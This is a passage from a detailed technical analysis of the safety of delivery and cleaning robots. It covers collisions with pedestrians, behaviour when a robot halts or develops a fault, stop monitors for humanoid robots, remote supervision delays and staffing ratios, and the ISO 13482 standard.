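It is difficult to predict how badly such robots injure people. Salvini, Paez-Granados and Billard (2021) point out in *Safety Concerns Emerging from Robots Navigating in Crowded Pedestrian Areas* that most collision data come from light robot arms moving at 2 to 18 m/s, whereas mobile robots weigh 20 to 250 kilograms, travel at up to 2 m/s and mostly hit people's legs. The available results also conflict. Tests with child dummies found a low probability of even minor injury from robots of 80 to 200 kilograms at speeds of up to 1.66 m/s, but research on robot arms suggests that any robot heavier than 16 kilograms should almost stop near people. The dummy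 tests rate the load on the head, neck and chest, so they may be a poor guide to injuries from falling on asphalt, as both the cyclist and the parking attendant describe doing.

### Complaints, claims and missing figures

Much of the evidence from streets consists of undated eyewitness accounts. Tu's *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?* mentions robots stuck in snow and an urban-mobility consultant who, as a guest at a Miami restaurant, watched two delivery robots block each other until one backed out. A councillor in Glendale, California, told MyJoyOnline that he had seen a stand-off between a robot and an elderly person, and broken-down robots causing obstructions. These accounts are credible, but they don't show how often such incidents happen.

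The claims about emergency vehicles are weaker. The Chicago resident who started a petition against the robots told MyJoyOnline that there had been reports of robots behaving erratically at crossings and blocking emergency vehicles, but he gave no date, street or vehicle. He also said that people often have to step into the road to get past a robot, and that a robot's safety flag had struck one person. His petition had about 4,400 signatures at the time, and IBTimes Singapore reports that 83% of respondents to a Chicago alderman's survey opposed the robots. These numbers measure opposition, which a single video can increase.

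Complaints that robots block wheelchair users are also mostly general, although the problem depends on the pavement's dimensions. David Rodriguez, a co-founder of the operator Robot.com, told Tu that a robot should not use a pavement where it cannot pass a wheelchair, but he declined to name a minimum width. Without a number, cities and wheelchair users cannot check whether the company follows this rule.

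Officials who deal with the robots every day can be much less worried. Santa Monica has one operator, Coco, with 50 to 100 robots. The manager of the city's programme told Tu that complaints about robots treating pedestrians brusquely were "pretty infrequent", but he gave no count. Even a low count would be hard to interpret, because people have to know whom to call before they can complain. Starship's European operations director told MyJoyOnline that the robots were "friendly" and "polite" and that perceptions had to change, but this does not address complaints about blocked paths.

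No public dataset appears to record the events that would settle these disagreements:

- injuries and near-collisions, together with the distance that the robots travelled;
- where robots stopped unexpectedly, how long they stood there and whether anyone could get past;
- how often a remote supervisor had to intervene, and whether the intervention came in time;
- delays to ambulances and fire engines.

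Official accident statistics don't fill the gap. The Estonian Transport Administration told ERR News that its accident register contained no casualties from delivery robots, but said some accidents may never have reached the police. The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*, an entry in a private register of robot incidents, links the Tallinn collision to four press reports but no court or regulator's document. It gives the model as "Bolt delivery robot", after the delivery platform. A register that depends on the press will over-represent incidents with good video and miss incidents such as a robot blocking a ramp for twenty minutes.

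According to Tu, more cities now require operators to report where their robots are, and Robot.com collected about 35,000 data points on pavement defects and obstructions in a year. Nobody publishes comparably detailed records of robot breakdowns.

### Halts that nobody can interpret

Two field studies looked more closely at ordinary encounters. For *Walking with Robots*, Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026) filmed two cleaning robots, one chest-high and one hip-high, during normal operation at a major European airport. From six hours of video they chose 40 clips of up to three minutes, then transcribed 22 shorter ones movement by movement. They picked clips in which something went wrong, went unusually smoothly or seemed typical, so the study can explain how trouble develops but not measure how often it occurs.

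In one clip, a robot stops in the middle of a hall, in the path of a couple and of a mother with a child. If it had kept moving, it would probably have been out of the way in time. The four people also stop, and for a few seconds nobody can tell whether the robot is giving way or has broken down. When they start to walk around it, the robot sets off too, into the mother's new path, and she pulls the child along to get past.

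Brown and colleagues call this the halting problem, a term from earlier research on self-driving cars. When a person stops to let someone through, a glance or a half-step usually makes the intention clear, and both people keep adjusting. A protective stop gives no such signal and looks the same whether the robot has detected a pedestrian, lost its position or run out of power. The restart also comes without warning. The airport robots mostly avoided collisions, so their safety chains were probably working as designed, but the robots still confused people and sometimes obstructed them for longer.

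A robot was cleaning an empty gate area when a plane arrived. It ended up behind a luggage trolley in the stream of passengers, and a supervisor had to drive it away by hand. Another robot steered into a café queue, stopped in front of the people who were making room for it, turned its wheel both ways and then went round them. A third clip shows a robot passing between waiting travellers and their bags and then halting in front of a toilet door. In each case the robot had no information about what the place was for, and a map does not show whether a gate is closed or has a plane behind it.

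The cleaning staff prevented worse problems by taking over when robots came too close to people, and they preferred to use the machines at night. Brown and colleagues accept that most of the delays were short and that passengers walked round the robots. But they worry that small frustrations add up as the number of robots grows, and that staff do unseen work to make the robots look autonomous. This is a reasonable inference, but six hours at one airport is not enough to show how large either problem is.

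Outdoors the pattern is similar, except that people do more of the avoiding. For *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By*, Cheon and Shin (2025) followed delivery robots on foot during weekday working hours, spending a week in a crowded central district of Seoul and a week in a quieter one on the outskirts. At both sites, pedestrians consistently gave way. The robots rarely moved aside, and instead sounded a horn or played the recorded request in the study's title.

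In the crowded district the researchers saw frequent near-collisions, because people walked fast, looked straight ahead or talked on the phone, and the robots were only 72 centimetres tall. At the quieter site the robots kept stopping and honking at lunchtime but moved smoothly outside the rush. They honked at people but not at banners, parcels or other robots in their way. The study mainly presents a research method, and Cheon and Shin call their findings partial, so it does not count the near-collisions.

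A horn partly solves the problem of a stopped robot, since it signals that the robot needs to get past. But people then have to move, and some can't hear the horn or move quickly. A blind person may hear it without knowing which way to step.

### Finding a suitable place to stop

Engineers of automated cars have faced the same problem, because a car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway is not safe. They use the term "minimal risk condition" for a stable, stopped condition that a vehicle reaches to reduce the risk of a crash when it cannot continue its trip. The usual example is a car that pulls over to the roadside. SAE J3016, the standard vocabulary for automated driving, also allows the vehicle to stop in its lane of travel, so a car in this condition may still be in a dangerous place. To stop somewhere better, the vehicle must be able to travel a little further after the fault, and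 its maker must decide which places are suitable.

A small change in where a pavement robot stops can determine whether a wheelchair can pass. The robots at Cheon and Shin's quieter site were 55 centimetres wide. On a pavement 1.5 metres wide, a robot of that size leaves 95 centimetres free if it stops against the wall, which is enough for most wheelchairs. If it stops in the middle, it leaves about 47 centimetres on each side, which is too little for any wheelchair. The maker can also rule out stopping in certain places in advance, such as dropped kerbs, tactile paving, doorways, emergency exits, tram lines and railway tracks. The robot then needs a map that marks these places and a working estimate of its own position.

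Snow, a jammed wheel or an empty battery can leave the robot unable to move. Somebody then has to push or carry it, but its spring brakes hold it in place when it has no power. A release lever that firefighters and passers-by can find would help, but it would also make the robot easier to steal. Brown and colleagues cite an earlier study from Tallinn in which passers-by spontaneously freed delivery robots from the snow, but an operator can hardly count on such help in a risk assessment.

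**A fault halfway over a crossing** is the hardest case. Suppose a robot crossing a 12-metre-wide road at 6 km/h develops a fault after 6 metres. It can stop there, finish crossing or go back.

If the robot covers the remaining 6 metres at full speed, it reaches the far kerb in 3.6 seconds. Retreating takes about 5.3 seconds, because the robot first has to stop and then speed up in the other direction. This assumes that it brakes and accelerates at 2 m/s² and reverses as fast as it drives forwards. On these assumptions, retreating is quicker only within the first 4.6 metres. If the fault limits the robot to 2 km/h, the remaining 6 metres take 10.8 seconds. A car at 50 km/h covers 50 metres in 3.6 seconds and 150 metres in 10.8 seconds. Assuming a reaction time of one second, its driver needs roughly 28 metres to stop on a dry road, and at night may easily notice a low robot too late.

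Speed is only part of the comparison, because each response relies on different parts of a robot that has just developed a fault.

| Response | What must still work | What remains dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the crossing | The brakes, and lights to warn drivers | Traffic, until somebody moves the robot |
| Finish crossing | Motors, steering, power, position estimate, detection of people ahead and vehicles from the side | Pedestrians ahead, if detection is impaired; a blocked kerb at the far side |
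| Retreat | The same, with detection to the rear as well | Pedestrians following behind; more time on the road if the robot is past the middle |

Stopping needs so few parts that a maker can demonstrate a high performance level for it. Finishing the crossing needs most of the robot, including navigation software for which nobody can calculate such a level. The maker therefore has to choose between a very reliable manoeuvre that ends in a bad place and a less reliable one that ends in a good place. Which is better depends on the fault:

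- If only the connection to the supervisor fails, everything on board still works. The robot should finish crossing and wait on the far pavement.
- If the camera that reads traffic lights fails, the robot no longer needs it in the middle of the road, and finishing is again the best choice.
- If a drive motor fails, the robot may have no choice but to stop, and its warning lights have to run from a power supply that the fault has not affected.
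- If the safety scanner fails, the two safeguards contradict each other. The safety chain stops the robot because it can no longer detect people, but leaving it on the road exposes it and the drivers to a collision.

The maker can partly resolve the last conflict by providing a reduced mode in which the robot crawls to the kerb with only a bumper or a second sensor for protection. At 2 km/h, a 40-kilogram robot has about 6 joules of kinetic energy, compared with 56 joules at 6 km/h, and can stop within about 25 centimetres. The risk to pedestrians may be acceptable if the alternative is a robot standing in traffic. But the reduced mode is then a safety function itself, because a fault in it could drive the robot blindly into somebody. A person directly in front of the robot must still be able to stop it, even in the middle of the road.

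It is much easier to avoid the decision. Before leaving the kerb, the robot can test its sensors and brakes, check its battery, confirm that there is free space on the other side, and compare the remaining green time with the time it would need after a fault. If a fault halfway across slows the robot to 2 km/h, the crossing takes 14.4 seconds, twice the normal time. If the operator requires that margin, its robots will miss many green lights and may need to wait on a traffic island on long crossings.

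None of this would have stopped the Tallinn robot, which misread the light and whose own checks detected no fault. If Starship's account is right, the back office moved the robot from the road to the kerb, a better place to stop, after its collision with a bus. This was possible because the robot's connection, a camera and its motors still worked.

### Robots that fall when the power goes off

All the options so far assume that a robot can stand still without power, but a two-legged robot cannot. Its motors keep it upright by correcting its balance many times a second, so if a safety switch cuts the current, it falls on whatever is beside it. Ding and colleagues call this the fail-passive gap. Conventional machines are fail-passive, meaning they are safe when switched off, and the standards on performance levels and stop categories were developed around such machines.

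Ding and colleagues at Siemens looked for the exact point at which the standards cease to apply. They put a Unitree G1, a commercially available humanoid, into the cell with the light curtain and radio link described in the previous section, a work area of 3 by 1.5 metres beside a conveyor. Every component up to the stop command was an industrial safety component with a known failure rate. Such components can reach performance level e and the equivalent grade in the parallel standard IEC 62061, safety integrity level (SIL) 3. The team took the supporting figures from a Siemens reference design and did not recalculate them for its own cell.

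The gap begins on the humanoid itself, which lacks the two monitored switches that cut the power at the end of the chain in the reference design. Instead, an ordinary on-board computer, not built for safety functions, receives the order and passes it to the maker's balancing software, which makes the robot stand still. Nobody has established how often that software fails or which of its faults a self-test would find, so no failure rate, and therefore no performance level, can be given for the whole chain. Ding and colleagues installed a standard industrial control program on the robot to receive the order, but they stress that this makes the interface tidier without making it certifiable.

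A humanoid also stops differently from a wheeled robot. A wheeled robot on level ground can usually stop sooner by braking harder. A humanoid that brakes too hard loses its balance, so there is a best braking rate, beyond which a stop becomes more dangerous. It can stop quickly with both feet on the ground, but in mid-stride it has to place the raised foot first, and the safety distance has to allow for the worst moment. Ding and colleagues put the longest total response at about 1.1 seconds. In that time a person walking at the standard 1.6 m/s covers almost 1.8 metres, which is more than the depth of the work area and doesn't include any movement of the robot towards the person.

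The robot came to a balanced stand in all twelve trials with an interrupted signal, but the true failure rate could still be as high as 22% (at 95% confidence). Even after a successful stop, a hazard remains because the robot needs power, sensors and software to stay standing. Ding and colleagues tentatively compare their stop to category 1, although the power stays on at the end, as in a category 2 stop. An emergency stop has to end with the power off, so a humanoid would first have to sit or crouch, or have something to hold it up.

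Some of the same engineers had worked on the stop itself a few months earlier. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, asked from which postures and movements a humanoid can stop safely at all. They gave the G1 a fixed fallback program that leads to a minimal risk condition, in this case an upright stance with both feet on the ground and the arms in a set position. They then defined the stoppability of a state as a probability:

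V(x) is the probability that the fallback program, started in state x, reaches the final stance within a time limit without a fall, a forbidden collision or an overextended joint.

A state counts as stoppable if V(x) is at least a chosen threshold. A neural network estimates V while the robot works, and if the estimate drops below the threshold, the robot stops before it reaches a state from which a stop would fail. This could be valuable because nobody knows when a person will press the emergency stop.

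Nobody can calculate V exactly for a machine with 29 joints, and testing it on a real robot would destroy the robot. The team therefore recorded the robot at work and copied its states into a simulator. They ran the fallback program from each state and noted whether it succeeded. Most states were easy, so uniform sampling wasted effort. Their method, PRISM, trains the network on a first batch, finds the situations where the network makes the largest errors, and samples those more densely in the next round.

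In simulation, the finished monitor recognised 87.9% of the unstoppable states and 94.3% of the stoppable ones. A monitor trained on a similar number of uniformly sampled states recognised only 78.3% of the unstoppable ones, and uniform sampling needed about 70% more data to reach a similar result (89.2%). With data from the real robot, the PRISM monitor recognised 94.1% of the unstoppable states in five new runs of the task, but it also classified 30% of the stoppable ones as unstoppable. A robot that reacted to each of these false alarms would often stand still for no reason, so the halting problem would return.

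Adjusting the threshold reduces one error but increases the other. At the most cautious setting in a separate simulation, the monitor caught 99.4% of unstoppable states but wrongly flagged 38% of the stoppable ones. Sun and colleagues conclude that accuracy above 99% satisfies the requirements of SIL 2, roughly equivalent to performance level d. This is hard to defend, because SIL 2 allows a safeguard in constant use less than one dangerous failure in a million hours. If the monitor had to catch one unstoppable state an hour and missed 0.6% of them, it would miss about six in a thousand hours, which is thousands of times too many even if only some of the misses led to harm. Ding and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the monitor, are more careful in the later paper, writing that such a monitor can reduce the remaining risk but does not by itself provide a certifiable failure rate.

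The training data also cover a narrow range of failures. Most failures in the simulator happened when the robot's legs were still and its upper body hit something during the stop, typically while it was picking up or putting down an object. The monitor therefore learned much more about arm collisions near a conveyor than about falls in mid-stride. It also performed worse on floors with more grip. When the team raised the simulated friction above the training range, the share of unstoppable states it detected fell from 88.8% to 74.7%, because feet that would otherwise have slid a little gripped the floor and the robot tipped over. Floors in a factory cell vary little, but a robot on a city street can step from polished stone to rough asphalt in a single stride.

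## What does a remote supervisor do, and how many robots can one person supervise?

According to Starship, the back-office staff who moved its robot to the kerb in Tallinn got involved only after the robot contacted them. Most remote supervisors work under similar limits. They see what the cameras show after a short delay, and often supervise other robots at the same time.

### Monitoring, remote assistance and remote driving

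In monitoring, the robot does all the driving. The supervisor sees its position, battery level and video, and can stop it or send a colleague to fetch it.

In remote assistance, the supervisor also gives the robot advice or permission. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) uses the SAE J3016 definition, in which a person at a distance gives information or advice to a driverless vehicle that has met a situation it cannot manage, so that it can continue its trip. The supervisor might confirm that a crossing is clear or mark points on a map that lead round a parked van, but the vehicle still steers and brakes itself.

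In remote driving, the supervisor steers, accelerates and brakes in real time. The robot does not need to be able to drive itself, so a company can start a delivery service with quite simple robots.

| Mode | What the supervisor does | What the robot must still do | If the connection drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Watches, stops the robot, sends help | Everything else | It can drive on for a while |
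| Remote assistance | Approves a move or suggests a route | Steer, brake, avoid people | It can finish or abandon the approved move |
| Remote driving | Steers and brakes | Limit its speed, stop for people | Nobody is driving, so it must act at once |

According to Serve Robotics' *Form 10-K*, its annual report for 2025, supervisors help the company's robots at road crossings, but in certain environments the robots drive without anyone overseeing their movement.

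A supervisor may watch the video continuously or look only when the system raises an alert. Zhou, Hong and Porfirio (2026), in *Attune*, find both in use and call the second "manage-by-exception". The South Korean delivery platform Baemin has moved from the first to the second. At first, one person had to watch two or three robots continuously. The system now passes on only the situations that require action, according to *배민 배달로봇 ‘딜리’ 상용화 2년* in the newspaper Segye Ilbo. This saves a great deal of labour, but nobody sees a problem that the robot fails to detect.

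### One intervention from alert to handback

Suppose a delivery robot reaches a building site where a fence closes the pavement and signs lead pedestrians along a marked strip of the road.

The robot first has to detect that it needs help, stop and send an alert. If it follows the fence into a dead end before sending the alert, the supervisor has a harder problem to solve. If it mistakes the road for a wide pavement, it never sends one. Brettin and colleagues describe the same failure in automated vehicles, which may not detect that they have left the conditions their makers designed them for. The maker can set the robot to send alerts earlier, but the supervisor then receives more trivial alerts and may start to dismiss them without looking.

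A supervisor who opens the video after an alert has to work out what is going on. *FleetScape* (2026), a study of how one person can direct a fleet of drones, divides situational awareness into perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next. Someone who has been watching the robot all along has already done most of this, but a supervisor responding to an alert starts from nothing. The robot's camera is less than a metre above the ground and may show a fence panel and people's legs but not the lorry behind them. *FleetScape* also notes that many control stations spread information across separate camera feeds, status panels and maps, which the operator has to combine mentally.

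When many identical robots work on similar streets, a supervisor can also open the controls for the wrong one. A command that is right for a robot at a fence could send another into traffic. The software can reduce this risk by showing the robot's name and street beside the camera picture and by blocking movement commands to any robot that has not sent a help request.

The supervisor must then judge whether the strip is wide enough, whether a car is coming and whether the people beside the robot want to get past. A person on the spot would look around and listen, but the supervisor has a delayed picture, often no sound, and perhaps two more alerts waiting, which makes it tempting to say yes quickly.

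Supervisors can also give wrong commands. In remote driving, they have to work out which control movement will produce the direction they want, given the way the machine is facing, and *FleetScape* describes this mental rotation as a known difficulty. If a supervisor accidentally puts one of Serve's robots on a collision course, the robot overrides the command and brakes. The German tests of the litter-collecting robot showed that the speed limit has to apply during remote driving too.

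Finally, the supervisor hands control back. The robot needs a correct estimate of its position, which it may have lost during the detour, and the supervisor and the robot must have the same information about which of them is in control. If they don't, the supervisor may turn to another robot while this one waits for a command, or the robot may set off while the supervisor thinks it is standing still. Control can also pass back and forth if the robot is close to the limit of what it can handle. Brettin and colleagues give the example of a system that allows at most 250 milliseconds of delay, on a connection whose delay hovers around that value.

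### Why a remote person cannot prevent a collision

If the video reaches the supervisor 0.5 seconds late, the supervisor takes 1 second to react, and the stop command takes another 0.2 seconds to arrive, the total delay is 1.7 seconds. A robot moving at 6 km/h (1.67 metres per second) travels about 2.8 metres in that time, before it starts to brake. These delays are illustrative, but none of them is extreme.

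With the deceleration used earlier, braking brings the total stopping distance to 3.5 metres, compared with 1.2 metres for the robot's own safety chain. If a pedestrian is walking towards the robot, the remote stop requires 7.6 metres of clear space instead of 3.0, and few encounters on a busy pavement begin that far apart.

The comparison is much worse at higher speeds. Serve's third-generation robots can reach 18 km/h. At that speed, a robot would travel 8.5 metres during the same delay and another 6.3 metres while braking.

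The calculation is also optimistic, because a one-second reaction time assumes that the supervisor is already looking at the right picture. If the supervisor first needs 5 seconds to notice an alert, open the video and understand the scene, a robot moving at 6 km/h travels another 8.3 metres.

A remote person therefore cannot be relied on to prevent collisions, so the safety chain on the robot must do it. Listing "the supervisor will stop it" as a protective measure in the risk assessment does not reduce the risk to a pedestrian who steps out in front of the robot. Serve Robotics argues that robots that rely primarily on human oversight cannot achieve the highest levels of safety, because people make mistakes. The arithmetic supports this view, though the company also has a commercial interest in it, as it presents its autonomy as cheaper than its competitors' remote operation.

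The supervisor is useful for decisions that can wait a few seconds or minutes while the robot stands in a safe place. Examples are whether to cross a road with broken traffic lights, whether to move after a collision, and whether to call an ambulance.

### When the connection fails

A robot cannot directly detect that its supervisor has stopped receiving pictures, so it also needs a watchdog timer for the connection. The control station sends a short message several times a second, and the robot stops if none arrives within a time limit. The timer has to run on the robot because a stop command cannot reach it over a broken link.

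A shorter time limit reduces how far the robot travels before the timer runs out, but it causes more needless stops. The table shows this distance and how often random message loss alone would stop the robot, assuming the station sends ten messages a second and each has an independent 1% chance of getting lost.

| Time limit | Travel at 6 km/h | Travel at 18 km/h | Needless stops per robot |
|---|---|---|---|
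| 0.2 s (2 messages lost) | 0.3 m | 1.0 m | 3.6 an hour |
| 0.3 s (3 messages lost) | 0.5 m | 1.5 m | one in 28 hours |
| 0.5 s (5 messages lost) | 0.8 m | 2.5 m | one in about 30 years |
| 2 s (20 messages lost) | 3.3 m | 10 m | practically none |

Losses on real connections come in bursts, so a half-second limit is less suitable than these numbers suggest. A robot that passes under a bridge or enters a district with an overloaded mobile network may lose contact for several seconds, and the limit would then stop it. The designer needs measurements from the actual route to choose a sensible value.

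The right limit also depends on the mode. In remote driving, nobody is steering once the link is lost, so the limit has to be a fraction of a second. In monitoring, the robot's own navigation and safety chain still work, so it may reasonably continue to the next wide stretch of pavement and wait there. Applying the remote-driving limit to monitoring would cause unnecessary stops.

A slow connection can be more dangerous than a lost one. If the video lags by three seconds while the periodic signal still arrives, the supervisor sees a crossing as clear when it no longer is, and nothing triggers the robot to stop. With time stamps, the station can show how old the picture is, and the robot can reject commands that took too long to arrive. After an interruption, the robot should also discard the last command, because the scene has changed since the supervisor gave it.

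Brettin and colleagues review several ways of preparing a road vehicle for lost contact. With the "free corridor" method, a remotely driven vehicle always keeps a clear strip ahead that is long enough to brake in. Other researchers plan routes only through areas with good network coverage and lower the speed when the connection gets worse. These measures make a dangerous loss of contact less likely but cannot rule it out, because the vehicle's maker does not control the mobile network's masts or how many people are using them.

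Stopping may not be enough to prevent a collision either. Some of the same researchers had earlier simulated a remotely driven car that loses its connection on an urban road and brakes in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. A rear-end collision was likely even when the car braked no harder than a human driver would. A pavement robot rarely has a vehicle close behind it, but if it loses its connection on a crossing, stopping could leave it in the path of traffic.

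### A proposal to limit where people may drive by remote control

Companies often present remote control as the solution for everything the automation cannot do, such as having a person steer a vehicle through a building site it cannot handle. Brettin and colleagues object that this removes the fallback where it is needed. If the connection fails inside the building site, the automation has to bring the vehicle to safety in a place it was not designed for. They call the result an undefined state, meaning that nobody can predict whether the vehicle will stop safely, stop unsafely or hit a worker.

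One proposal would allow remote control, whether by steering or by advice, only where the vehicle can reach a minimal risk condition by itself, without a connection. The maker would give the vehicle a dedicated fallback system for this manoeuvre and define the conditions in which it works, such as road type, speed and weather. Remote control would be limited to those conditions. For example, the automated driver might handle a motorway only when it is dry, while a remote driver could also handle it in rain because the fallback system works in rain. Neither could handle snow, so an authority could permit the vehicle on that road in summer and refuse it in winter.

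The main benefit is that the maker no longer has to prove in the safety argument that a mobile network is reliable, which is practically impossible, but only that the vehicle can stay safe without one. Brettin and colleagues expect that ordinary quality management would then be enough for the connection.

They are open about the costs:

- Remote control can no longer extend a vehicle's territory without limit, which was much of its appeal.
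- The fallback system has to master the same difficult conditions that defeated the normal automation, although only for the short trip to a safe stop.
- With no driver to take over, such a vehicle amounts to a Level 4 system, meaning one that drives without human backup within defined conditions. A company that chose remote driving to avoid building one would have to build a good part of it anyway.

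The proposal allows exceptions outside these limits, such as rescuing people in a natural disaster, but these need further study, according to the paper. The proposal is a concept with a worked example and has not been tested on the road. One of its four authors works for Vay, a Berlin company that develops remotely driven vehicles. A German regulation of July 2025 partly addresses the same problem. It requires remotely driven vehicles to have a function for reaching a minimal risk condition, but does not specify the function's design in detail.

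Pavement robots can easily meet this condition in many places, because a slow robot on a wide pavement can draw to one side and stop. The condition is hardest to meet where robots tend to ask for help. For example, if a building site diverts pedestrians onto a marked strip of road, the supervisor could steer the robot along the strip only if the robot could get off it alone after losing contact. Otherwise, the robot would have to wait at the fence, in the way of pedestrians, until somebody collected it.

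### How many robots one person can help

A supervisor who only responds to alerts can help one robot at a time, so the number of robots one person can supervise depends on how often each needs help and for how long. Robotics researchers call this number "fan-out" and estimate it by comparing how long a robot stays active with how long each interaction takes.

If each robot needs an average of 2 minutes of help every 30 minutes, one person can supervise at most 15 robots, because helping them would take the full 30 minutes.

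The practical limit is much lower, because calls do not arrive neatly one after another. If they arrive at random and the length of the help also varies randomly, queueing theory gives the average wait. The load r is the share of the time for which the supervisor is busy:

r = robots × 2/30

mean wait = 2r/(1 − r) minutes

| Robots | Load | Mean wait | Calls that wait more than 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
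| 5 | 33% | 1 minute | 6% |
| 10 | 67% | 4 minutes | 29% |
| 12 | 80% | 8 minutes | 49% |
| 14 | 93% | 28 minutes | 79% |

Doubling the fleet from five to ten robots quadruples the wait. The formula overestimates the wait for larger fleets, since a robot that is already waiting does not call again. If each robot runs for 28 minutes between calls, a more exact calculation gives a wait of about 2 minutes for ten robots and 5 minutes for fifteen. But the formula can also underestimate the wait, because real calls are not independent. A sudden downpour or a network failure can make all ten robots call at once, and the last one then waits 18 minutes.

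A robot can wait four minutes for help beside a wall without causing harm, but not on a crossing or in front of a wheelchair ramp. An operator can put urgent calls at the head of the queue, but with ten robots an urgent call would still wait 1.3 minutes on average unless the supervisor stops helping another robot to answer it.

Sharing the work helps more. If two supervisors look after twenty robots together, the ratio is still one to ten, but the average wait falls from 4 minutes to 1.6, because one of them is often free while the other is busy. The wait therefore depends on the size of the team as well as the ratio. A single supervisor with a small local fleet has no colleague to take over during a long call or a toilet break.

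### What companies disclose

Panasonic's delivery robots in Japan had one supervisor for every four machines in 2023. *CostNav* (Kim, Seong and colleagues, 2025), a study of the economics of delivery robots, quotes filings from that period in which Serve estimates that one supervisor can monitor up to four moving robots and that the robots can navigate more than 80% of their environment autonomously. As of January 2024, fewer than one delivery in 500 required physical assistance. Serve's annual report for 2025 states only that one supervisor can oversee several deliveries at once.

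Kim and colleagues list the 80% figure in their table of inputs as the share of deliveries that need a remote operator, but the passages they quote describe how much of a robot's surroundings it can handle alone. A robot could handle 80% of its surroundings alone and still need help on nearly every trip, for example if each trip includes a difficult crossing.

The newest figure is far higher. In December 2026 Baemin's operator, Woowa Brothers, announced that one person can now oversee more than 20 robots around its shop in Seoul's Gangnam district. According to The Korea Times' *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help* (2026), remote interventions per delivery have fallen to about an eighth of their initial level, and the robots cover 99.2% of their distance without intervention. Woowa attributes the improvement to a change from constant watching to assigned tasks.

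These are company figures. The robots cover a little over 7,000 kilometres a month and operate 14 hours a day. With 20 robots, that is about 12 kilometres per robot per day, or two hours of driving at 6 km/h. On average, only about three of the 20 would then be moving at any moment, though more would be at mealtimes. Serve's older figure was for up to four moving robots, so much of the apparent increase from four to twenty could come from counting parked robots.

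The 99.2% figure has a similar weakness because it is based on distance. The remaining 0.8% is roughly 56 kilometres a month, which a robot covers in about nine hours at 6 km/h. That would be a tiny part of the supervisor's 420 operating hours. But a robot that waits at a kerb for three minutes while a supervisor studies the traffic adds no distance, so the figure leaves out much of the work. Minutes of help per hour would be the right measure for staffing. Woowa has published neither this nor the initial number of interventions per delivery, so an outsider cannot work out how many interventions an eighth represents.

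Under the staffing formula, one person supervising twenty robots can keep the average wait at one minute, as with five robots in the example, only if each robot needs its 2 minutes of help no more than once every two hours. Robots delivering within 2.5 kilometres in a well-mapped neighbourhood may well need help that rarely, but a robot in its first week in a new city would probably need it more often.

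Supervision costs less per delivery when each person supervises more robots. Kim and colleagues use a wage of 24 dollars an hour, 25 deliveries per robot per day and a delivery fee of 3.49 dollars. By a rough calculation from these figures, a supervisor working a 12-hour day costs 2.88 dollars per delivery with four robots, which is most of the fee, and 58 cents with twenty. Serve had revenue of 2.8 million dollars in the third quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of 59.2 million, Reuters reports.

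Besides supervisors, Serve employs field workers who clean and charge the robots, load them onto lorries and rescue them when they get stuck in potholes or fall over, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Delivery robots have his old job* (2026). In January they responded when a Waymo driverless taxi collided with a delivery robot in downtown Los Angeles. Serve's chief executive, Ali Kashani, told the newspaper that these jobs "scale with the robots". At the 2024 rate of one rescue per 500 deliveries, a fleet of 2,000 robots making 25 deliveries a day each would need up to 100 rescues a day.

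That rate is for supervised robots, so it does not show how well they would do alone. Kim and colleagues tested seven navigation systems without supervision in a simulated city, with 100 short delivery runs each. Depending on the system, 9% to 36% of runs ended with a robot that had tipped over or hit something so hard that a person would have had to recover it. When they tried the most successful system on a real robot outdoors, this happened in two of eight runs. Serve's systems are presumably better than these research systems, but the gap is so wide that supervisors and careful choice of routes probably account for part of it.

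### What happens to a supervisor's attention

People do not respond perfectly as soon as they are free, although the queueing model assumes they do. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) describes the "out-of-the-loop" problem, in which automation takes people away from active control and continuous monitoring, so they know less about the current situation and perform worse when they have to act.

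The 2026 study measures situational awareness (SART) and workload (NASA-TLX) with questionnaires in which participants rate themselves. Self-ratings are easy to collect and do not interrupt the task, but a participant who has overlooked a child in the video doesn't know it and may rate their awareness highly.

In *Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface* (2025), participants supervise two simulated ground vehicles that drive themselves across rough terrain on separate routes, and can take over a vehicle to drive it faster. They also do a secondary task meant to distract them. At certain points, the simulation pauses so that the experimenters can test what the participants know about the situation. This is closer to a supervisor's actual work than a questionnaire is. However, taking over is optional in the simulation, whereas a supervisor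 on a real street may have to take over because something has already gone wrong.

To study where supervisors look, Zhou and colleagues tracked participants' eyes as they watched videos of two robots working at the same time, with three camera views per robot. Afterwards, participants replayed some of the moments when their gaze had jumped and explained why. All participants shared some gaze patterns, but others differed between people and scenarios. The explanations came from memory and may be partly invented, and the study used only two robots, far fewer than twenty. Still, the result is a reason to distrust a single ratio of robots to supervisors for everybody, because the same screen can suit one supervisor and distract another.

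Zhou and colleagues also suggest adjusting the robots' behaviour to the supervisor. While one robot is doing something risky, the others should avoid drawing the supervisor's attention. On a pavement, a robot with a minor problem could wait quietly by the wall while the supervisor helps another robot across a road.

A supervisor who watches four robots continuously for hours may be looking at the wrong one, or at none, when something happens. If the supervisor instead responds to alerts from twenty robots, they start each case without context and hear nothing when a robot makes a mistake without detecting it. Operators could measure both weaknesses by adding staged incidents to supervisors' normal work and timing their responses, much as airports insert images of fake weapons to test baggage screeners.

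## What do the safety standards for service robots require?

A maker has to decide how fast its robot may drive, how reliably it must stop and what it does when it loses the connection to its supervisor. Technical standards set rules for some of these decisions and leave others to the maker's risk assessment. The main international standard is ISO 13482, *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014), which ISO decided in 2021 to revise. North America has its own standard, UL 3300.

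### Which robots ISO 13482 covers

According to ISO's guidelines *Robotics — Application of ISO 13482* (2019), the only international safety standard for robots before 2014 was ISO 10218, written for industrial machines. ISO 13482 covers "personal care robots", which contribute directly to people's quality of life outside medicine. It concentrates on three types: mobile servant robots, which fetch objects or give information; physical assistant robots, which support the body (an exoskeleton, for example); and person carrier robots, which transport people.

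The guidelines compare a mobile servant robot to a waiter or a receptionist, so a robot that guides library visitors fits the category easily. A delivery robot also fits, at least for the customer who receives a meal. A robot that scrubs an airport floor is harder to place because it serves nobody in particular, and the guidelines put robot vacuum cleaners and mowers in a separate household category.

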